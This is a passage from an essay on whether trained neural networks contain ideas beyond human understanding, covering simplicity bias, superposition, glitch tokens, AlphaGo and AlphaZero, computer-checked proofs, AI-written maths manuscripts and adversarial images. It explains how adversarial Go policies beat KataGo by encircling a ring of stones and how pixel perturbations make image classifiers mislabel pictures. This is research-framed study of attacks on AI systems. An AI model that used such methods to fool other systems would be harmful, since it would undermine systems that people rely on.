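If each possible behaviour took up an equal share of the space of settings, training would be hopeless. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested whether the shares are equal for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

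They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function came out. If all functions were equally likely, they should never have seen the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. By the formula that fits their counts, the most common one appears about once in 89 draws, and they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten the list of their 128 answers. The theory they relied on gives an upper limit on a function's probability, which falls exponentially as its complexity rises:

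P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants.

Most functions are complex, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that in ordinary networks the bias toward simple functions is just strong enough to cancel that growth. A network with random weights is therefore about as likely to compute something simple as something complex.

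They also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights of a certain kind of network from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. With the weaker bias, the networks did much worse at learning simple functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than average. A learner with no bias did no better than chance, because 2^64 functions fit the 64 training examples and it was equally likely to pick any of them.

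Real training follows gradients instead of drawing weights at random. Still, an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that, to a first approximation, training arrives at each function as often as random drawing would if you kept only the draws that fit the training data.

This work makes it more plausible that a trained network contains what Dennett calls a real pattern, with a description shorter than the data. I would not conclude much more than that, because a simple function may not be easy for people to understand. For example, the million-bit string that met Dennett's test follows a one-sentence rule, but most readers would never spot it, and a compression program that looks for repeated chunks could barely shorten the string. Also, these networks had only seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. A language model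 has to store names, dates and spellings that follow from no rule, so even its shortest description must be long.

### What lies close to a trained network

Some weight settings that training never tried are useful. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, added a little random noise to all the weights at once, and tested the results on maths and other tasks. They defined *solution density* as the probability that such a random change improves a model's score by at least a given margin. Improvements were rare around small models, but the density rose steadily with model size, and the largest models were densely surrounded by improved versions, the "thickets" of the title.

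The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola therefore tried a crude way to improve a model. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on some sample problems, and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. This method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, but the comparison favoured it because the reinforcement-learning models usually gave a single answer without a vote. On an untrained network, it achieved almost nothing.

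Some of the improvement was superficial. Gan and Isola examined one model's gains on school maths problems and found that on 19.0 per cent of the questions the original model had already produced the right number, but in the wrong format. On another 12.3 per cent, a right answer replaced a wrong one.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They left every weight alone and gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected the best copies and held a vote as before. On a set of competition maths problems, a model that normally scored 63.3 per cent reached 81.3 per cent this way, compared with 74.7 per cent with noise in the weights. Varied answers, a selection step and a vote seem to be enough, without hidden experts nearby. *On Potentiality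 and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about the experts themselves. In a search across 18 models, on average only about a fifth of the 20 best noisy copies still beat the original on new problems.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and they tested no language model with more than seven billion weights. But neither explanation supports the idea that untried weight settings contain something alien. The nearby networks are versions of the same model that behave slightly differently, and people wrote the problems and can check the answers.

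### Crowded activations and full weights

Two findings are evidence against the claim that most of a network is unused. One is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge.

A layer with only two dimensions can represent three features by giving each one an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks turn negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects the right features but at half strength.

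Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves when features are rare. One network fitted five features into two dimensions by representing them as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

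Because of superposition, a neuron that seems to do little on most inputs may still contribute to many rare features, so it is risky to call it redundant. Superposition also makes single neurons hard to read, which is why researchers developed tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the features. But it depends on most patterns of activation never occurring, so it does not refute that claim. The three arrows work well only because the three features seldom appear together.

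The other finding is that language models trained on random strings of tokens memorised at most about 3.6 bits per weight (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025, *How much do language models memorize?*). Random strings contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits the model saved in describing the strings, and kept adding strings until the total stopped rising.

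Other experiments give different capacities. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per weight using another family of networks and random labels. The capacities Morris and colleagues list are also for networks of at most seven million weights, so applying them to a network with a trillion is a guess.

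If the figure does carry over to today's models, they are full. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. In their experiments, models memorised text until they ran out of room and only then began to rely on general patterns.

The weights may be storing as much as they can even though many of their bits hold no memorised content. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised its capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *Physics of Language Models* reports that rounding weights to 8 bits loses no knowledge, while rounding them to 4 bits cuts the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. So a network that stored 3.6 bits in each 8-bit weight would leave more than half of its bits without memorised content, though some of those bits may still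 matter to the computation.

Weights that are idle at one moment may also be needed at another. Many very large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a small part of the network. *Physics of Language Models* found that models using just 8.8 per cent of their weights at a time could store almost as much as ordinary models of the same total size. None of this affects the claim about untried settings, because the number of possible settings doesn't depend on how much of the network is used.

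### Inputs that training never covered

Occasionally an input reaches a part of the space that training missed. The network looks up a separate list of numbers for each token, and training adjusts that list mainly when the token appears in the text. Developers usually choose the vocabulary beforehand from strings that are common in some collection of text. If they then train the model on a different collection, some tokens may hardly ever appear, and their numbers stay close to their random starting values.

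Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across such tokens in early 2023. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a participant in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. When asked to repeat it, an OpenAI model answered "distribute". Other such tokens produced evasions, insults or unrelated words.

Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Their method looks for tokens whose weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then tests whether the model can repeat each one. They found under-trained tokens in models from many developers, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its new vocabulary were phrases from spam and pornography websites, and that they could make the model give nonsensical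 answers.

The missing-meaning explanation is most clearly right in these cases. "SolidGoldMagikarp" meant something to people on Reddit, but the model had learned almost no use for it during training. The network still had to assign a probability to every possible next token, so it produced an answer anyway. Researchers can explain why the answer "distribute" was strange without finding a hidden message in it, and a developer could give the token an ordinary use by training the model on enough text that contains it.

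Stephen Wolfram's essay *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023) explores a different kind of gap, the one between concepts that people have named. An image generator turns a description into a list of numbers and then draws a picture from the list. Wolfram started from the numbers for a cat in a party hat and moved away from them in various directions. Nearby numbers still produced cats in hats, and he called this region "cat island". Further out, the cat disappeared, leaving shapes and textures that he had no words for. He called the space between named concepts "interconcept space" and compared its pictures to what an alien mind might imagine.

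The odd pictures aren't good evidence of alien concepts. Wolfram chose the numbers himself, and the generator would have drawn something whatever he chose. To find an alien concept here, researchers would have to show that the generator enters one of these regions in ordinary use and that its results get worse if they prevent this. Even then, having no word for a texture is a small obstacle, because people could learn to recognise it from a few hundred examples and name it.

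### Whether size alone puts a network beyond us

The argument that a network is too large to understand doesn't depend on these unused regions. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, points out that such a model has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times on a single piece of text. He concludes that any precise explanation of its behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

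Sarkar gives a reason to expect this to get worse. An explanation has to leave things out because people can absorb only so much, and that limit does not grow with the models. A page of English takes up roughly 24,000 bits. AlexNet's weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 80,000 times as much, and a trillion 8-bit weights over 300 million times as much. A one-page explanation of the larger network must therefore omit far more.

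Whether Bowman is right depends on what "precise" means. If a precise explanation has to account for every connection, he is right, but the same would be true of a glass of water. Sarkar makes this point with the equations of fluid dynamics, which describe how water flows while ignoring its molecules. Engineers understand the flow even though a glass of water contains far more molecules than any network has weights.

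The comparison with water is limited, because the details of individual molecules mostly average out, while the facts a model has memorised don't. You can't use a general law to predict which year a model associates with some minor battle. These facts make a model large in the way a library is large. Nobody can hold a whole library in mind, but a competent reader can understand any page of it. The worrying case would be a single mechanism too large to divide into pieces that a person could follow, and we can't find out whether a network contains one by counting its connections.

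*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the difficulty of understanding large models comes mostly from what they have to represent, rather than from the matrices. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent most of what people write about, so any system that predicted it equally well would be about as hard to understand. The post compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable, shortly before Kepler used the same tables to find his laws.

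The astronomer is a convenient example because we know there were short laws to find. It can't establish the post's later claim that "Nothing is inscrutable". The post also presents no other system that predicts text as well as a neural network, so nobody can check whether one would be easier to read.

Its main claim fits some of the evidence. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks do arithmetic, as we would expect if subject matter were the main obstacle to understanding a network. But the small size of these networks could also explain that success. A better test would train equally large networks on arithmetic and on all of human writing, and compare how far researchers got with each. The arithmetic network should be much easier to understand if subject matter is the main obstacle, and about equally hard if the number of weights is.

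If the post's view is right, a base model is also less likely to have alien concepts. People wrote the text it learns from, so most of the complexity it has to capture has already been put into words by someone. This argument is weaker for a system that learns by playing against itself or searching for proofs, because it may find things no human has understood.

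## Moves and proofs that were right before anyone understood them

Programs that play games or search for proofs don't have to imitate people, so they may find ideas that no human has had. Their results are also easier to test than a chain of thought, because anyone can check them without understanding how the program found them. The rules of Go determine who won, and a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. If a program keeps beating champions with moves that look absurd, those moves can't all be noise. Similarly, a proof that passes the check isn't gibberish, even if it is hard to read.

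Human limits can explain why we fail to understand something only if it has content to understand. A formal proof clearly does, because the same lines would not prove a different theorem, and the proof fails if you delete a line that later steps rely on. So the only open question about such a proof is whether people can learn to understand it.

A single move in a game is harder to judge, because winners make bad moves too. To test one move properly, you would have to play out the position many times both with and without it.

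### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. AlphaGo had first learned from expert human games and then improved by playing against itself.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go players learn early that the third and fourth lines are the efficient places to claim territory, and that pressing an opponent down from the fifth line gives away too much of the side. *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a web page about the move, quotes Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating live: "I thought it was a mistake." Fan Hui, a European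 champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said he had never seen a human play it. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017).

AlphaGo also estimated that a human player was very unlikely to choose the move. An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture puts the estimate at one in ten thousand, about thirty times lower than the chance of picking that point at random from the roughly 325 that were empty. But this number predicted human behaviour and didn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo also looked ahead and used a second network to predict who would win, and it played the move on that basis.

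AlphaGo won the game, and the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report describes move 37 as the apparent turning point. By then Redmond judged that AlphaGo had played some "innovative and dangerous looking moves" and made them work. Players later explained the move as a trade of territory on the side for influence over the centre. Territory and influence are among the oldest ideas in Go, but the judgement that the trade was worth making in this position was new. Teachers had treated a useful rule of thumb as if it had no exceptions. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw the move.

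### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

People often cite move 37 as knowledge that only a machine had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) also cite it this way in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, and they set out to find chess concepts that humans lack and teach them to people. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts could still be read from the program's activations.

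AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines that it rated clearly worse. If the preferred line follows a plan, they reasoned, something in the network's activations should be stronger all the way along it. So they searched for a list of numbers *v*, one for each activation in a layer, that satisfied this condition at every step *t*:

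v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is those after *t* moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in *v* and adding the results. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. A list of all zeros satisfies the condition trivially and has to be excluded. Many other lists can also satisfy it, so the researchers preferred those in which most of the numbers are zero. Each list was a candidate concept. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, chose different moves.

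The researchers applied two filters to the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

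The second filter tested whether a concept was new. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is rare in human play, at least as the network represents human play. It may still be easy for humans to learn, since nobody had tried to teach it to them.

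Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
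|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If each concept counts as one measurement, gains that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times, which is still evidence of learning but much weaker.

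The experiment also had no control group. The grandmasters may simply have noticed that the right answer was usually a strange quiet move and started looking for one. The researchers raise this possibility, but reply that top players search for such ideas anyway. They could have tested for this by teaching a grandmaster one concept and then setting puzzles on another. They made a similar comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

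It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which loses material by the usual count of 9 points to 6. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved and left Black's king exposed. Any club player can follow that explanation, and it uses only familiar chess ideas. But the researchers admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. So a grandmaster who "learned the concept" chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions and could usually say what that move was for, but nobody has put the concept as a whole into words.

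Edward's child at the chessboard knew every concept in the explanation but could never put them together. The grandmasters seem to have started in a similar position and then improved after limited study, with only a set of solved examples to learn from. This doesn't tell us how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable and nobody tested the discarded ones on people.

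### When the strange move is a blunder

A superhuman player can still make mistakes, so move 37 is not a reason to trust one whenever it does something odd. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was so bad at Go in general that human amateurs could beat it.

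The attack gets KataGo to form its stones into a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones. Once the researchers had seen the attack, they could carry it out themselves. One of them, a strong amateur, beat KataGo while it was searching 100,000 positions per move, a level at which top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In one published game, the outline of the ring was in place by move 41. He had loosely surrounded it by move 133, and the program could not save it after move 189.

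A student going through that game between moves 133 and 189 would see a superhuman player leave a huge group of stones in danger and play elsewhere. The student might suppose that the player has seen something too deep for people, when in fact it has missed something that a careful beginner could see. The student can't tell which explanation is right from the move alone, only from how the game continues.

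Repairs have helped only a little. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on three defences: extra training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. None held up against newly trained attackers. In February 2024, KataGo's developer also added positions from two more recent attacks to the program's training. The researchers then adapted one of their attackers, which again surrounded a ring of stones, and it won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker tricked KataGo into placing a stone that gave away two stones.

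Here people understood a position that the program didn't. KataGo's weakness is an odd fact about a network that an amateur was able to learn from a few example games. Nobody yet knows how to remove the weakness through training.

### Proofs too long for anyone to check

Mathematicians had to decide decades ago whether to accept a result that no person could check. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of 1,482 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer showed that you could take it out, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put it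 back without needing a fifth. So no map needs a fifth colour. Appel and Haken later wrote that the result dismayed mathematicians who hadn't followed the work, because the proof relied on computers and the calculations made it so long.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that this was something new. On the traditional view, a proof is *surveyable*, which means a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko described the result as a traditional proof with a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with "a well-thought-out experiment". Mathematicians who accepted it would be accepting a theorem partly on the kind of evidence physicists use.

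Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters because we need some way to check a proof, and that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof. His view seems better, since a proof can be easy to survey and still be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem was short and elegant, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how philosophers brought Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments into the dispute, and think that some of the supposed problems disappear when he is read more closely.

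Tymoczko's worry about error has also become less pressing. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist, used a proof checker to verify the whole argument, including the program that dealt with the arrangements, so people now have to trust a small checker instead of a large one-off calculation.

But people also want to learn from a proof why a theorem is true, and a checker doesn't help with that. A team simplified the proof in 1997, reducing the list to 633 arrangements. Another team published a new proof in 2026 that needs 8,202, which makes it harder to survey than the original. Even so, mathematicians learned from it, because it uses parts of the map that earlier proofs ignored and gives a much faster way to colour large maps. For a map with a million countries, the number of steps falls from about a trillion to roughly twenty million. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the 2026 proof,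 told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

After fifty years, people completely understand the strategy of the proof, but no one has found a short reason for the result, and there may not be one. Each case is easy enough to follow, and the obstacle is how many there are.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of 1/2. It contains a claimed proof that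 none has a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought such a result "complete science fiction", according to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts that collects mathematicians' first reactions.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The others depended on human readers, who quickly found mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors,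 according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Go move can be checked without being understood, but more than half of these proofs came with no such check, and some of their strange passages may just be wrong.

Many of them are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, Infobae reports, although Hector Pasten in Santiago thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did.

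Bad writing explains at least some of this, and people can fix it. OpenAI had people edit the manuscript on the zeta function for readability before releasing it. Other proofs turned out to contain familiar ideas. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He could see at once what the model had done, even though it had used the trick in ways its inventor hadn't.

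Lean proofs are a stricter test of whether a machine has gone beyond human concepts. A model can introduce a notion that no mathematician has used, but the checker will reject the proof unless the notion is defined in terms that lead back to basic notions people chose. A checked proof therefore can't contain an alien concept in the strict sense. The proof can still be far too long to take in, and a reader who can unfold every definition may have no idea why anyone would want the new notion.

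The check shows only that the Lean code proves the statement written in Lean. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the theorem. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem but that the paper contains something else, and OpenAI concedes that its models may have produced two different proofs. This resembles the language model that adds numbers by rotation and then writes that it carried the digits. In both cases the answer is right, or probably right, but the readable explanation describes another method, so studying the Navier–Stokes paper may not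 show a mathematician why the checked proof works.

Some results can't yet be studied. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Using a result and understanding it

OpenAI's October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and the result removes technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work. But nobody has finished checking the proof, and Kim doesn't know "whether anyone understands this proof even today", according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times in Russian. He can use the theorem as a fact, but he can't use the method that led to it.

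The same thing may happen with larger results. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. 72news.ru cites a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof, but gives no details. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. She added that mathematicians need to know why something is true, not just that it is true.

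Schut and colleagues measured how much teaching helped chess grandmasters, but nobody has yet done the same for mathematicians and the October manuscripts. The grandmasters roughly doubled their score on AlphaZero's puzzles but still missed more than half, and the researchers think they might have improved further with unlimited time. By late November, mathematicians had been working on the manuscripts for less than two months, and some expect to need years. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on the major results, which would make a good experiment if someone recorded the results. Specialists could study a checked proof and then try its method on a problem the manuscript doesn't mention. Success would show that they had understood it. If they could follow every line but still couldn't reuse any of its ideas after years of trying, Nagel's comparison with nine-year-olds would begin to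 seem fair.

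## Inputs that look like noise to people and inform a model

Networks can respond to details of an input that people don't notice at all, whereas a mathematician who can't follow a machine's proof can at least see which lines are the problem. In a well-known example, researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could see the difference. A network that had recognised the panda then labelled the picture a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images.

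Language models and image generators respond in consistent ways to made-up words, scrambled sentences and lists of random-looking numbers. The information that produces the response might be in the input, where a good enough reader could find it, or it might depend on the weights of one particular model, in which case no other reader could learn anything from the input. Researchers can often find out which by giving the same input to a separately trained model.

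### How a panda becomes a gibbon

To make an adversarial image, an attacker changes the picture and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. The attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability of "gibbon", then moves every pixel in the direction that raises it. Each pixel must stay within a few steps of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

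Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a neuron multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 1 and lowers all the others by 1, the sum rises by about 1,500. If each number goes up or down by 1 at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about 4.

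Pictures made to fool one network often fooled others into giving the same wrong label, even when the others had a different design or different training pictures. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes how this finding challenged researchers' first assumption, that each network had picked up accidental quirks of its own training pictures. If the errors came from such quirks, networks trained on different pictures shouldn't make the same ones.

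### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks agree because they have all learned the same real patterns. To make this precise, they treat a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If there are two classes, with labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful when

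E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero. E stands for the average over all pictures, so the condition means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is also *robust* if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A cat's ears are robust, because no slight change in brightness removes them. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as well until an attacker reverses it.

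Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether ordinary photographs contain useful features that are not robust:

1. They trained a network on photographs with correct labels.
2. They took each training photograph, for example one of a cat, and picked a target class, such as "dog". They changed the pixels slightly until the network answered "dog".
3. They labelled the changed picture "dog". To a person, it was a photograph of a cat with the wrong label.
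4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule that, for example, assigned every cat the class "dog" and every dog some other class. They used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

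| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that guesses gets 10 per cent. With random targets, the visible animal says almost nothing about the label, and a network that could use only what people see would do little better than guess. (The researcher Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information does leak through, but not much.)

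The fixed rule gives the more striking result, even though the scores are lower. A network that learned only from the visible animals would call cats "dogs" and get every test photograph wrong. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both the visible cat, which was paired with the label "dog" in training, and the faint pattern that was paired with the label "cat". The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so it must often have followed the faint pattern.

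The second network was tested on ordinary photographs that no network had altered. Although the first network made the patterns that the second learned, its peculiarities would not have helped to label these photographs unless they matched something in the photographs themselves. The patterns are therefore real by Dennett's test, because knowing them helps to predict the labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the changed pictures to check how well the patterns carry over to other networks. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network, as you would expect if they were all using the same patterns.

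This doesn't explain every adversarial image. Preetum Nakkiran built some that fool one network and no others, and he found that a new network could not learn to classify anything from them. So if two pictures have equally faint specks, one may contain a pattern common in photographs while the other exploits a defect in a single network, and a person can't tell which is which by looking.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the useful patterns as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". I don't think brittleness makes a pattern incomprehensible. A pattern that tiny changes to the input can reverse will be hard to see, but it may still have a short description that people can understand. Ilyas and colleagues also ran no experiments on people.

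### Lens flare and feathers

Buckner accepts the result but asks what the patterns belong to. A pattern can reliably predict something without being a property of it. You can work out from the lens flare in a photograph where the sun was and how bright it was, but the flare's shape comes partly from the lens. A scientist who studied the flare as an object in the sky would be mistaken. Buckner calls such patterns *artefacts*, and thinks the way a network processes pictures may produce some too.

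He recalls that while working in Germany, he had visual migraines only when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days, probably because the light flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but people wouldn't call them a feature of the forest.

A pattern that people can't see may still be real. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain strong contrasts for them. Buckner concludes that nobody can yet say which of the networks' patterns are artefacts. He suggests finding out which design choices produce a pattern, whether very different methods also detect it, and whether acting on it changes anything else (curing the migraine, for instance, would not have changed the forest).

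Buckner applies the third test to protein folding. In its first contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, the program AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 proteins. He speculates that such programs rely on patterns spread along the whole protein that people can't recognise. If chemists could use one of those patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not an artefact.

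The adversarial patterns look fairly real by his second test, because networks of different designs detect them. But the networks learned by similar methods from similar photographs, so they may share an artefact, which weakens this evidence.

But even if the patterns are as real as the birds' colours, they don't much support the explanation that human understanding is limited. People can't see the extra colours, but they can photograph feathers in ultraviolet light and explain what the contrasts do for the bird. A faint pattern in a photograph may be no different, because a computer can exaggerate it until anyone can see it, although someone would still have to work out what it has to do with cats.

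### Whether people see any of it

People may notice more in these pictures than they think. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed volunteers 48 abstract pictures that AlexNet had labelled as familiar things such as bagels and pinwheels. For each picture, the volunteers saw AlexNet's label and a random one from the set, and guessed which the machine had chosen. They agreed with the machine 74 per cent of the time. In a harder version with all 48 labels to choose from, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88 per cent of volunteers did better than chance.

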